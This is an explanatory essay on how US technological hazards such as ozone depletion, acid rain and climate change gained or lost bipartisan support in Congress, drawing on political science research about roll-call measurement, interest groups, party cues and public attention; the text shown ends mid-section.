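# Technological risks that kept cross-party support in the United States, and whether AI can

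## What counts as a bipartisan risk issue, and how to tell

Over the past half century, Democrats and Republicans have several times acted together against hazards that technology created or made worse. These include the thinning of the ozone layer, acid rain, the Year 2000 computer bug, genetic discrimination by employers and insurers, opioid addiction, online harm to children, and cyberattacks. Some of these agreements lasted, while others broke down after the law passed. In other cases, the parties agreed about the danger but fought over the bill. Artificial intelligence now worries members of both parties, but it is unclear whether this will lead to lasting agreement, as with the ozone layer, or deep division, as with climate change.

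Whether a risk issue counts as bipartisan depends partly on the definition. Politicians and reporters use the word for anything from a bill with one sponsor from the other party to a unanimous vote.

### Polarization, sorting and the party gap

Polarization, in the strict sense, means that opinion in the whole population moves from the middle to two opposed ends. Partisan sorting means that people's views on an issue come to match their party. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view or vote yes.

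Sorting can open a wide gap between the parties without any polarization. Suppose 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans favor a safety rule, so the gap is zero. If 30 of the Democrats who opposed the rule switch to supporting it, and 30 of the Republicans who supported it switch to opposing it, support becomes 80% among Democrats and 20% among Republicans. The gap is now 60 points, but 100 of the 200 people still favor the rule.

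Something close to this happened with abortion. *Once More Unto the Breach* (Fiorina, 2024) uses five decades of surveys to argue that Americans as a whole have changed their views little on when abortion should be legal. The average Democrat and the average Republican also differed little until the early 1990s. Then the parties moved in opposite directions, and their shifts largely offset each other in the national figures. An issue can also divide the country without dividing the parties. Civil rights in the 1960s and the Vietnam War caused violence, but the Democratic Party included the fiercest people on both sides, so neither issue set one party against the other. Fiorina calls the parties' divergence sorting, while some scholars call it polarization. He objects that by their definition the election of 1860, on the eve of the Civil War, would not count as polarized.

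He also finds that sorting started earlier and went further among candidates, officials and donors than among ordinary voters. About a quarter of Republicans in his data still say abortion should always be a woman's choice. A small party gap in a poll is therefore a poor guide to how Congress will vote.

### Opinion, votes and lasting support

An issue can have bipartisan support in public opinion, in congressional votes, or for a law after it takes effect, and support at one of these stages does not guarantee support at the next.

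Party leaders affect how much bipartisan support shows up in votes, because they choose which bills reach the floor. Laurel Harbridge, a political scientist, counted a House bill as bipartisan if at least 20% of its cosponsors (the members who sign on to it) came from the party opposite its sponsor. By her figures in Good Authority's *Congress is more bipartisan than you think*, bipartisan cosponsorship fell by less than 20% between 1973 and 2006. Among the cosponsored bills that got a recorded vote, the bipartisan share fell much further, from 84% in the Congress that began in 1973 to 51% in the 1995–96 Congress. Members kept cosponsoring bills across party lines, but leaders brought fewer of those bills to a vote. Harbridge's *Is Bipartisanship Dead?* concludes that roll calls can make the parties look divided even where they agree on the substance.

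Lasting support is harder to observe and takes years to assess. The usual signs are renewals, budgets and attempts at repeal. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) describe a case where cross-party support was missing from the start. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 on a party-line vote, creating tax credits for clean energy. Three years later Republicans, also acting alone, dismantled or began to phase out many of those credits after companies had invested in reliance on them. A broad vote at passage presumably lowers that risk but does not remove it. Republican support on acid rain, for example, later fell away.

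### The hazard and the remedy

The parties agree on a hazard when both accept that the danger is real and serious, and on a remedy when both accept the same law or program against it. A non-technological example is the repair of the Electoral Count Act, the 1887 law on counting presidential electors' votes.

Curry and Lee recount that after Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, members of both parties acknowledged that the old law on counting electoral votes was dangerously vague. They disagreed about which courts should hear disputes, how much power governors should have, and whether to add wider voting reforms. A House committee wrote a bill with a long list of grounds for challenging electors, and 10 House Republicans voted for it. Senators from both parties wrote a narrower bill and adjusted it to meet Democratic objections, and it became law in December 2022 with little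 controversy remaining. Both bills addressed the same hazard, so the party gap depended on the text of the bill.

### Putting a number on it

For a roll call, which is a vote that records each member's choice, the party gap is

**party gap = 100 × | (Democrats voting yes ÷ all Democrats voting) − (Republicans voting yes ÷ all Republicans voting) |**

Apart from the scale, this is Rice's index of party dissimilarity, which dates from the 1920s. *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting* (Cox and Poole, 2002) describes the index as widely used. A roll call vote, by contrast, is either bipartisan or not, and it is bipartisan if a majority of each party votes the same way. Here are two invented votes in a Senate of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans.

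| Vote | Tally | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes | Party gap | Bipartisan vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 92–8 | 48 of 50 (96%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 8 points | Yes |
| Close | 52–48 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 76 points | No |

The gap in the first row is small partly because of arithmetic, so it doesn't prove deep agreement. With only eight no votes in an evenly divided chamber, the gap cannot exceed 16 points, even if all eight come from one party. On a 52–48 vote, it can reach 96 points.

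Party leaders also have little reason to spend effort on a vote whose result is already certain. The political scientists Snyder and Groseclose built a method on this idea. As Cox and Poole explain, it assumes that when the winning side has more than 65% of the vote, members are free of party pressure and their votes reflect what they and their constituents want. If that assumption is even roughly right, a 92–8 vote doesn't show how the parties would behave if the outcome were in doubt.

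A final vote can also be hard to interpret because bargaining has often removed the disputed parts of a bill or balanced them with others. Curry and Lee describe both methods in the Covid relief laws of 2020. In March, the Republican proposal grew from $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion as negotiators added Democratic priorities. In December, each party gave up the item it most wanted, which was aid to state and local governments for Democrats and a shield against lawsuits for Republicans. Negotiators can also use side payments, which are benefits written into a law to win over those who would otherwise lose by it. A large majority for such a package suggests that most members found enough in it to like, but not necessarily that they agreed on the remedy. The problem is worse with omnibus bills, which bundle many subjects. The electoral count reform passed inside a spending package, so the final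 vote on that package is almost useless for measuring the party gap on electoral counting.

A close vote that splits both parties is better evidence, because leaders on both sides have strong reason to press their members, and the members still do not vote along party lines. If 26 members of each party vote yes, the tally is again 52–48, but the gap between the parties is zero.

Large gaps also need careful reading because, as Cox and Poole point out, the index rises both when parties press harder and when the members of each party come to think more alike. Some votes also hide disagreement. Harris Public Policy's *Why roll call votes don't always reveal what lawmakers believe* summarizes a study of House roll calls from 1889 to 2022, in which the political scientists Fowler and Lewis allow for members who vote against bills they prefer to the existing law. Such members probably think the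 bill does not go far enough, according to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*. When hard-liners vote no alongside the other party, the gap shrinks even though the two sides still disagree.

### The path of a bill

A bill goes first to a committee, whose chair can hold hearings on it, open it to amendment or ignore it. Most bills never leave committee. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a party with 53 seats, the Republican total after the 2024 elections, needs seven votes from outside the party. The filibuster doesn't apply to budget reconciliation, which covers taxes and spending, or to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent rules of federal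 agencies.

Both chambers must pass the same text. When their versions differ, a conference, which is a temporary joint committee, may write a compromise, or leaders may settle the differences informally. Each chamber then votes again, and the president signs or vetoes the result. Much of this now happens very late in a two-year Congress. In the Congress of 2023–24, 168 of 274 laws came after Election Day, according to Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026).

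A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can forbid them from doing so. Members who agree on everything else in a bill may still divide over its preemption clause.

### How often the parties legislate together

Across all roll calls, majorities of the two parties now rarely vote the same way. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) classed 85.3% of votes in 2025 as party unity votes, in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. The previous record was 74.6%, in 2023. Nominations inflate the figure because the Senate often votes twice on the same nominee, once to end debate and once to confirm. The longer series in Brookings' *Party Unity Votes in Congress, 1953-2022* (2024) also rises, from 27.1% of House votes and 36.5% of Senate votes in 1972 to 53.1% and 83.1% in 2022. But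 the share can change sharply from one year to the next. In the House, it rose from 40.0% in 2010 to 75.8% in 2011, the year Republicans took over the chamber, probably as much because of what leaders chose to put to a vote as because members changed their views.

Curry and Lee got a very different result by counting only the votes that produced laws. Over the past 50 years, the average bill that became law passed with 77 votes in the Senate and 78% of the House, and these figures changed little as the parties became more polarized. For laws on a standard list of important enactments, the averages were 77% in the Senate and 70% in the House.

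To check whether these averages merely reflect routine business on which nobody disagrees, the two authors looked at what majority parties most wanted. They read the opening speeches of every Speaker of the House and Senate majority leader from the Congress of 1985–86 to that of 2023–24, along with every bill in the low numbers that leaders reserve for their priorities (H.R. 1 to 10 in the House and S. 1 to 5 in the Senate). This gave them 312 agenda items, and they wrote a legislative history of each. The majority got a law on 152 of them, a little under half. Only about 21 of those laws (14%) passed without significant support from the minority party. On 78% of the 152, most of the minority party voted yes in at least one chamber.

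Whether a vote counts as bipartisan depends on the threshold. For important laws, Curry and Lee also use a lower one, support from at least 10% of the minority party. With Democrats in the majority, the hypothetical 52–48 vote would meet it, although 43 of 50 Republicans voted no.

The 85% rate of party-line votes and the 14% rate of party-line successes are compatible because they measure different things. The first covers everything on the floor, including nominations, amendments and procedure. The second covers only priorities that succeeded, and the 60-vote rule blocks most bills that only one party supports. The broad coalitions behind new laws are in good part a result of this rule, so they don't show that the parties agree about most things. Of the 312 priorities, 160 never became law.

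The data on agenda items end in 2024, and the Congress that followed looks less cooperative. By October 2026 it had enacted 121 laws, the second-fewest by that point in a term in four decades. Pew Research Center found that 24 of them only reversed federal regulations or a District of Columbia law. When Republicans passed a similar batch of reversals in Trump's first term, Curry and Lee classed it as one-party lawmaking.

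### Why the successes alone cannot explain themselves

The same kind of selection can mislead any study of risks that stayed bipartisan. Suppose a large industry backed the law in eight out of ten such cases. That wouldn't show that industry support kept the parties together, because industry might also have backed action in eight out of ten cases where the parties split. Someone who studied only the bipartisan cases would never find out. Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable.

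The remedy is to include cases that came out differently. The most useful are pairs of similar hazards where only one divided the parties. Ozone depletion and climate change both involve industrial gases, damage to the atmosphere and early warnings from scientists, but only climate change became a partisan issue. Comparing a single issue at two dates also works, because the hazard stays roughly the same while the politics changes. Action on acid rain lost Republican support, and the partisan split on nuclear power narrowed. Comparing rival bills on the same danger, such as those on the electoral count, separates the effect of the proposed policy from that of the hazard. Bills that never reached a vote also belong in the comparison, since leaders may have kept them off the floor because they would have split a party.

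Possible explanations include the organized interests (companies, unions, professions and campaign groups) that press lawmakers, party cues (leaders' signals to followers about which side is theirs), and the amount of public attention an issue gets. There are fewer than a dozen cases and about as many possible causes, so comparing the cases will not isolate the one that mattered. It can still show that a condition was not necessary for agreement, if the parties held together without it, or not sufficient, if they split despite it.

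## How organized interests divide the parties or leave them united

Party-line voting has risen unevenly across issues since the 1970s. Jochim (2012), in *The Making of Partisan Issues*, sorted House roll calls from 1975 to 2004 into 18 issue areas and tracked the gap between the parties in each. The gap grew by about 2.6 points a year on civil rights and 1.9 on health care, but by only 0.3 on energy, too little to distinguish from no change. The commonly cited causes of polarization, such as the South's move to the Republican Party or the growing power of party leaders, should have affected every subject at once, so on their own they can't explain why the parties split over some subjects and kept cooperating on others.

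The mix of votes doesn't explain it either. Procedural votes usually split the parties more than substantive votes do, but in most of the 18 areas the gap between the parties did not widen as procedural votes became more common. Jochim argues that much depends on which organized interests press Congress about an issue.

### Dimensions of voting

In *Issue Politics in a Polarized Congress* (2013), Jochim and Jones sorted House votes from 1965 to 2004 into the same 18 areas, using the coding scheme of the Policy Agendas Project, a database of what governments work on. They then worked out how many dimensions it took to describe how members voted in each area.

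A dimension is a way in which members divide. In agriculture, for example, members disagree about farm subsidies and also about food safety. If supporters of subsidies are split over stricter food rules, a member's vote on subsidies doesn't reveal how she will vote on food safety. Describing her views takes two positions, one on each question, so agriculture has two dimensions. If every Democrat voted one way on both questions and every Republican the other way, a member's party would predict both votes, and there would be only one dimension.

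Labor, housing, economics and health care had a single dimension on average. Science, foreign trade, agriculture, public lands, transportation, energy, foreign affairs, business and defense had two or more. Jochim and Jones compared the years up to 1980 with the years after and found that education, health care, science, public lands and transportation lost dimensions. The average education vote set only about 22% of the parties' members against each other in the earlier period, but at least half of each party against the other in the later one. Agriculture, defense, trade and energy kept more than one dimension. Labor, social welfare and economics had divided the parties from the start and changed little.

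More recent work also supports the idea that a bill's subject matters. *Policy and the structure of roll call voting in the US house* finds that a bill's topic and the committees involved help predict votes, while members' ideology does not. The data, described in *Policy and the Dimensionality of Congressional Roll Call Voting*, are House votes on final passage from 2009 to 2014. They leave out procedural votes, so they probably make the parties look less divided than they were.

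### Why new issues divide the parties late

In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress took on many problems that it had left to states or private companies, including pollution, health care and crime. Jochim and Jones found that few of these issues divided the parties immediately. At first, members treated many of the new programs as distributive, meaning that the programs handed out benefits and no particular group seemed to pay. For example, a member could vote for clean rivers without knowing which factories in her district would have to install filters. The parties divided later, when agencies carried out the laws and it became clear who would be regulated and who would bear the cost.

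Federal aid to schools shows that parties that divide late over an issue can reunite, even when the remedy becomes more demanding. As Jochim recounts, Congress renewed the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 with little dispute until Ronald Reagan, campaigning in 1980, called for abolishing the Department of Education. By the mid-1990s, congressional Republicans were fighting President Clinton over school spending and national standards. Then in 2001, large majorities of both parties passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which greatly expanded the federal role in schools.

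The evidence for this explanation is mostly about timing. In Jochim's figures, the party gap grew fastest on civil rights, health care and the environment, all areas where the federal government had recently expanded its role. But the South was moving to the Republican Party in the same decades, and Jochim and Jones accept that this mattered too. Their account implies that a broad vote for the first law on a hazard is weak evidence that the parties will agree on the remedy once companies have to comply.

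### How competing groups divide the parties

Jochim argues that parties compete for voters when public attention is high, and for organized groups when it is low. She calls the competition for groups the mobilization dynamic. These groups have resources that parties need, such as campaign money, volunteers and expert knowledge.

On some issues, only one set of groups takes an interest. Tobacco subsidies were one such issue until the 1970s. A party that opposed them would have lost farmers' support and gained nothing, because opponents of the subsidies had no organization to reward it. Both parties therefore had reason to court the farmers, and their agreement served the growers. Bipartisanship of this kind can mean that nobody with influence is raising the hazard.

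The parties' incentives change when groups with opposing demands get involved. The groups may be new, or they may be existing ones that take up a new issue, as environmental groups did when they pressed for oil-spill rules after the Exxon Valdez tanker accident. Each party can then win support by taking a side, and each has reason to stay loyal to the groups it already works with. Jochim thinks the parties are unlikely to offer a compromise instead, because groups hold strong views and often criticize bipartisan deals that give away part of what they want.

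If one side later turns its attention elsewhere, the parties lose their reason to fight. In 1995, Republican leaders held their members together long enough to reform farm subsidies, but the conflict soon faded because, Jochim argues, it had no firm basis among organized groups.

A new program gives groups an agency to lobby and rules to dispute, so a law that passes easily can create the opposing sides that later divide the parties over it. This mobilization is consistent with the delay that Jochim and Jones describe.

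### Measuring competition between groups

To test the idea, Jochim compared agriculture, energy, transportation and public lands from 1988 to 2004. Voters paid little attention to any of them. When surveys asked people to name the country's most important problem, energy never accounted for more than 3.7% of answers, and the other three accounted for essentially none. The opposing sides were also similar across the four issues, with business on one side and environmentalists, consumer groups and unions on the other. For each issue, she randomly sampled five House hearings a year, for a total of 340 hearings and 3,489 witnesses.

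She sorted the witnesses into six categories, such as business, public interest groups and research experts, and calculated

**interest diversity = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₆²)**

where each *s* is one category's share of the witnesses. The result is 0 if all witnesses come from one category and 0.83 if the six categories are equal. In agriculture, business supplied 62% of witnesses and research experts 20%. The six squared shares add up to 0.44, so interest diversity is 0.56.

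This measure counts a professor or a state official as a competitor of business, which may be wrong. Jochim's second measure, business advantage, therefore counts only witnesses from business and public interest groups, and adds the squares of the two groups' shares. It equals 0.5 when the two sides are even and 1 when one side supplies every witness. In agriculture, where business witnesses outnumbered public interest witnesses by more than ten to one, it was 0.85.

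| Issue | Interest diversity | Business advantage | Average party gap, 1988–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.56 | 0.85 | 31 points |
| Energy | 0.73 | 0.63 | 34 points |
| Transportation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 34 points |
| Public lands | 0.81 | 0.51 | 40 points |

The party gap was widest where the two sides were most evenly matched, but four issues are too few to show much. Jochim also followed each issue over time and found that the party gap narrowed in years when business advantage rose. The correlations were −0.75 for agriculture and between −0.96 and −0.98 for the other three issues. Those last figures are surprisingly close to −1, since the shares come from only five hearings a year and chance alone should weaken the correlations.

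A regression that accounts for other influences, such as the ideological distance between the parties and whether it was an election year, gives a more modest estimate. Its coefficients imply that going from an even balance to complete dominance by one side would narrow the party gap by about 6 points. An increase in interest diversity as large as the difference between agriculture and public lands would widen it by about 5 points. Both effects are noticeable but much smaller than the growth in the party gap on civil rights or health care over the same decades.

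The name "business advantage" is also misleading, because the formula measures how lopsided the contest was and gives the same score whichever side dominates. On public lands, for example, public interest witnesses outnumbered business witnesses four to three.

Cause and effect are harder to separate, because committees choose their witnesses, and members who are already fighting over an issue have reason to invite their allies. Jochim acknowledges that hearings can be staged but doubts that the bias changed much over time. However, control of the House changed in 1995, which changed who picked most of the witnesses.

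### Energy and public lands

Of the four issues, energy and public lands moved in opposite directions. Between 1988–96 and 1997–2004, the average party gap rose from 29 to 39 points on energy and fell from 42 to 37 on public lands. Jochim found that the number of public interest witnesses rose by 84% at energy hearings and fell by 61% at public lands hearings. The change in House control can't easily explain both shifts, since the same Republican majority ran both sets of committees.

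In the early 1990s, environmental groups focused on public lands. Timber companies had cut much of the old-growth forest, and the groups wanted to protect the rest and limit damage from grazing. Clinton and congressional Democrats took up their demands, while Republicans defended the industries' access. With Congress deadlocked, Clinton protected large areas by presidential proclamation.

Energy was much less contentious at the time. Oil was cheap, and companies' profits were poor. The Clinton administration continued its Republican predecessor's support for deep-water drilling and helped to expand subsidies for oil and gas. The industry was also divided, because coal, oil and gas, and nuclear power each dealt with separate parts of government and competed with one another for subsidies.

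In the late 1990s, energy prices rose and concern about global warming grew. Environmental groups, which had won some of their battles over land, turned to energy. They demanded an end to subsidies for fossil fuels and new rules to make those fuels cleaner. These were largely the same organizations that had fought over land. Their shift helped bring party conflict to energy, but the parties also influenced the groups, which were partly reacting to Republican plans for more domestic drilling.

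The comparison is good evidence that a subject's partisanship isn't fixed, but weaker evidence about hazards with different opponents. In health care, for example, companies often fight one another, and some technical issues interest only experts. Jochim deliberately left out such cases, so her results don't show how the parties respond when an industry is split.

Groups may also matter less than she suggests. Adler and Wilkerson argue in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* that many voters hold politicians responsible for conditions in the country, which gives members of both parties a reason to solve problems. If they are right, a serious hazard could produce bipartisan action even while organized groups fight over it.

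### Whether leaders or voters move first

Competition between groups may explain why parties fight over an issue, but not why each party takes the side it does. The political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson proposed an answer in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of how race came to divide the parties. In O'Brian's summary (*Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization*, 2020), party leaders first take a clear position at a critical moment, then activists respond, and ordinary voters gradually change their views or their party to match.

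From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the national parties held similar positions on civil rights. Democratic leaders avoided the subject because their coalition included both Black voters and white Southerners. In 1964 President Johnson and the national Democratic Party embraced the civil rights movement, while the Republican nominee, Barry Goldwater, attracted white voters who resented it. Carmines and Stimson concluded that leaders had a choice, and that either party's voters could have come to support civil rights. Other scholars have applied their theory to abortion, defense spending and the environment. One finding in its favor is that party identification didn't predict people's views on abortion, defense spending or civil rights until party leaders had taken clear positions.

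Related theories give the leading role to activists and interest groups. They hold that groups can work their way into a party and make their demands a condition of winning its nominations, because most voters pay little attention. In *From Personal to Partisan*, Karol and Thurston studied abortion in the California State Assembly, one of the first modern legislatures to deal with the issue. They argue that legislators' personal characteristics, such as religion, may matter less as ties between parties and groups develop. If this holds for other issues, early cross-party alliances based on members' own convictions may not last.

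O'Brian disagrees with the claim that leaders or activists could have taken the parties in either direction. In opinion surveys dating back to the 1930s, he found that people with more conservative views on race also tended to be more conservative on gun control, abortion, women's rights and the environment. This was true before the parties took positions on those issues, and even among people who didn't know where the parties stood. When the parties divided over civil rights, racially conservative voters who moved to the Republicans brought their other views with them. Republican candidates then had reason to take conservative positions on abortion and guns, both to win primaries and to attract conservatives who were still Democrats.

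Abortion is his main example. His article *Before Reagan* (2019) reports that by 1970, opponents of abortion already tended to hold conservative views on civil rights, the Vietnam War and feminism. By 1972, these opponents were also more likely to vote Republican for president, although the parties had not yet taken clearly different positions on abortion. This is compatible with the finding about party identification, since many people vote for another party's presidential candidate long before they stop identifying with their own party.

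Many early opponents of abortion were otherwise liberal and wanted to work with the Democrats. They found more allies among Republicans, O'Brian says in *How racial realignment ignited the culture war*, a Niskanen Center interview about his later book. He accepts that leaders shape opinion once the parties have settled positions, but his claim is about the earlier stage, when politicians are still working out what will win votes.

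Carmines has since developed a different view of how voters sort. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue that partisans have moved apart on whole groups of related issues at once, and that the two parties polarized at different times. On race, Republicans polarized early, while many Democrats stayed neutral or conservative until recently. A new issue might therefore divide the parties quickly if voters see it as part of a familiar dispute.

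O'Brian has strong evidence for the order of events on abortion, but it doesn't show that every issue could have turned out only one way. Economic opinions had no comparable link to views on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks if the parties had divided only over economics, Republicans could plausibly have become the party of abortion rights. How freely leaders can choose their party's position on a new hazard may depend on which older attitudes it evokes.

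### What the accounts predict for a new technological hazard

Suppose scientists discover that a solvent used in many factories harms people who live nearby. Jochim and Jones's account predicts that the parties would agree at first, perhaps on a law that funds research and orders an agency to set limits. They would divide when the agency published the limits and manufacturers learned what a replacement would cost.

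In Jochim's account, the outcome depends on which groups lobby Congress. If only manufacturers do, both parties will probably leave the solvent alone. If environmental groups demand a ban and manufacturers resist it, each party will back its allies. The parties could unite behind a strong remedy if manufacturers also wanted one, for example because they had a substitute to sell. Jochim didn't test that possibility, but it follows from her argument that parties need opposing groups to sustain a fight.

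Issue evolution predicts that Democratic and Republican voters will differ little until a president or another prominent leader takes a side, and either party could end up supporting a ban. In O'Brian's account, a ban is more likely to become a Democratic cause if the people who worry about the solvent already hold liberal views on the environment and race. If concern about the solvent is unrelated to those views, leaders have more freedom to choose their party's position.

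These accounts can all be partly right, because they describe different stages and different people. But issue evolution and O'Brian's account differ about voters at the start. To test this difference with a survey, researchers would have to ask people about the solvent before party leaders had said anything about it, then check whether their answers matched their views on older issues.

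## How party leaders and public attention make an issue partisan

Competing interest groups give parties a reason to fight, but most voters never hear from lobbyists. They learn about a new hazard from the news, where they often see which side each party's leaders have taken before they form an opinion.

### Party cues

A party cue, or signal from a party's leaders, can draw that party's voters toward a position and push the other party's voters away from it. Most people can't judge a scientific dispute for themselves, so they use cues as shortcuts. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes these shortcuts as often unreliable. People who follow politics closely need them less but still use them. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, taking their party's position lets them confirm that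 they belong.

Attaching a president's name to a policy can reduce support for it. *Presidential Cues and the Nationalization of Congressional Rhetoric, 1973-2016* (Noble, 2023) describes a 2021 poll by an Oklahoma firm. The firm told half of its respondents that an infrastructure bill would expand Amtrak train service in the state, and 71% were in favor. It told the other half that President Biden had unveiled the same plan, and support was 14 points lower, though a majority still favored it.

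People follow their party more closely when the parties look far apart. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) showed this in two survey experiments, one on oil and gas drilling and one on legal status for young immigrants. Participants read strong or weak arguments for and against a proposal. Some were also told which party supported it and whether the parties were far apart or fairly close. When one argument was clearly stronger, Democrats and Republicans both tended to favor that side if the parties were close or weren't mentioned. When the parties were far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they felt surer of their opinions. If the result holds outside the experiment, good evidence about a hazard will persuade fewer people once the parties have visibly split over it.

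Voters also see more party cues now. According to the Breakthrough Institute, politicians appeared in about a third of stories in leading news outlets in the late 1970s and in two-thirds by 2016. A newspaper can therefore spread party cues even if its reporting is accurate and balanced.

### Democratic cues and Republican doubt about climate change

Before the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases, Republicans and Democrats had similar beliefs about climate change. In Gallup polls, the gap between the parties in the share who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) put more weight on the role of party leaders, especially Democratic ones, than on the common explanation that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks misled the public.

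One study combined nearly 200 opinion polls into yearly measures of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly measures from 2001. It used software to track each party's messages about climate in the news. Skepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic messages increased. Changes in opinion didn't predict changes in the messages, according to the summary in Big Think, so the politicians do not seem to have been reacting to the polls.

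Democratic leaders' messages about climate change were more frequent and clearer than Republican leaders' messages. The Breakthrough Institute reports that since the 1990s at least 90% of Democratic leaders' messages had endorsed climate science or action to limit warming. During George W. Bush's presidency, under 20% of Republican leaders' messages cast doubt on the science. The best-known messenger was Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. Around the time of its release, 75% of Republicans viewed him unfavorably, and in 2007 he featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change.

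One series can predict another without causing it if both respond to something else. Democrats may have talked most about climate when they had a bill to pass, and Republican voters may have disliked the bill more than the Democrats promoting it. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more doubt about it. The experiment is better evidence of cause, but it measured an immediate response to one message in a sample that doesn't represent the country. Republican leaders also contributed more over time. In Barack Obama's second term, over 40% of their messages rejected climate science or policies to limit warming.

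The experiment is relevant to any technological hazard because the Democratic politicians in it endorsed the science. Cues from politicians can end agreement about the hazard itself, even before anyone proposes a remedy.

Some beliefs hardly change in response to political cues. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives take in is perhaps the best predictor of their doubt about climate change but is unrelated to their doubt about evolution. Views on evolution probably rest on religious commitments that politicians did not create. Most people have no such commitments on a new and technical subject.

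Polls on health insurance and immigration also show party gaps opening as leaders took sides, though they are weaker evidence of cause. The Liberal Patriot's *How Issue Consensus Turns to Dust* reports that nearly three-quarters of Republicans in 2006 wanted the government to do more to provide health insurance. By 2019, after the fight over Obama's health care law, 40% did, while Democrats had barely moved. Part of that drop may come from the question, because the government was already doing more by 2019 and a person with the same views could answer differently. On immigration, Democrats moved most. In 2003, 47% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans said immigrants made the country stronger. Those shares later moved to nearly 90% and 40%.

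### When the president champions a bill

The president is the one politician whose position almost every voter knows. Frances Lee, of Curry and Lee, argues in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) that this gives the other party a reason to oppose him even when it might otherwise agree. A law he championed helps his party at the next election, so it may hurt the other party's senators.

Lee compared Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 on items that the president championed with votes on other items. Presidents might choose subjects that divide the parties anyway, so she controlled for the content of the issue, in effect comparing votes on a president's tax bill with other tax votes. She also analyzed ideologically divisive issues separately. The parties were consistently farther apart on the president's items. These controls can't rule out that presidents pick, within each subject, the bills that their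 own party wants most.

Jochim tested a similar idea on House votes. She measured the president's attention to an issue by its share of the State of the Union address and found no clear effect on the party gap. The two results may be compatible, because her figures average all the votes on an issue. A president could divide the House over his own education bill while both parties supported other education bills, and the average would hide that division.

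The president's opponents also help associate him with a bill. Noble searched nearly two million floor speeches from 1973 to 2016. In every Congress, House members from the opposing party mentioned the president in a larger share of their speeches than members of his own party did. Noble then showed people a speech by an invented senator. When a Republican senator mentioned Biden, Republican respondents approved of the senator more and were less willing to compromise. A president who stays quiet about a bill may therefore still become part of the debate, because his opponents benefit from mentioning him.

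### The case for keeping an issue quiet

If prominent leaders divide voters, a bill that few people notice may do better. Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon's "Secret Congress" theory, published in 2021 in Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring, is that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't watching.

Their evidence is a list of substantial laws that attracted little notice. In Obama's last two years, Congress rewrote federal school policy, authorized $305 billion for transportation and banned plastic microbeads from cosmetics. Under President Trump, it passed tougher rules against money laundering, put $35 billion into clean energy research and cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. Few people thought of the hydrofluorocarbon measure as a climate bill, though it addressed climate change, which divided the parties elsewhere.

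Another example allows a rough comparison. In 2021, reporters followed every meeting between Biden and Republicans about his infrastructure plan. During the same months, Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito and Democratic senator Tom Carper wrote a bill on roads and other surface transportation, and their committee approved it unanimously.

Yglesias and Bazelon reason that publicity makes it riskier for members of Congress to vote for the other party's bills. Primary voters say they would rather have a representative who fights the other party than one who helps their state. A Republican who votes for a famous Biden bill gives Biden a win and may face a primary challenger for it. If few people have heard of the bill, she can vote for it and take credit at home. Yglesias and Bazelon conclude that advocates should teach congressional staff about their issue, look for allies in both parties,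 and avoid loud campaigns and party labels.

Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* objects that low coverage may be a result of bipartisan agreement rather than its cause. Reporters like conflict, so a popular bill that nobody opposes gets little coverage. Front-page stories seem unlikely to have turned a drinking water bill into a party fight. The article also points to the infrastructure law of 2021, which passed the Senate with votes from both parties despite heavy coverage. This counterexample is weaker than it looks because, although the bill needed Republican votes, only 19 of the 49 Republicans who voted supported it.

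There are other reasons for doubt. A list of quiet successes leaves out the thousands of bills that die unnoticed each Congress, so obscurity alone is clearly not enough to pass a bill. Public lands divided the parties in Jochim's data even though voters gave the issue almost no attention. Curry and Lee counted majority-party priorities, most of them prominent, and found that few became law without significant support from the minority party.

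A better test would use bills that lost coverage by accident, such as when a hurricane filled the news the week of the vote. If those bills drew more cross-party votes than similar bills in ordinary weeks, the lack of coverage itself would explain some of that support.

### The case for public attention

Jochim predicts nearly the opposite. Each party has a reputation on each issue, which pollsters measure by asking which party would handle the issue better. A party with a poor reputation on an issue can safely ignore it while voters are thinking about something else. Once voters start to care about the issue, the party can lose seats because of its reputation, so it has reason to compromise. Jochim calls this the opinion dynamic.

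She gathered 452 polls from 1980 to 2004 on the economy, defense, the environment, education, foreign affairs and crime. For each issue, she calculated the reputation gap, the difference between the shares of people who preferred each party. If 60% prefer Democrats and 35% prefer Republicans, the reputation gap is 25 points. She measured public attention by the percentage of people who named the issue as the country's most important problem. Her regression gives

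**change in party gap for each extra point of attention = 0.41 − 0.03 × reputation gap**

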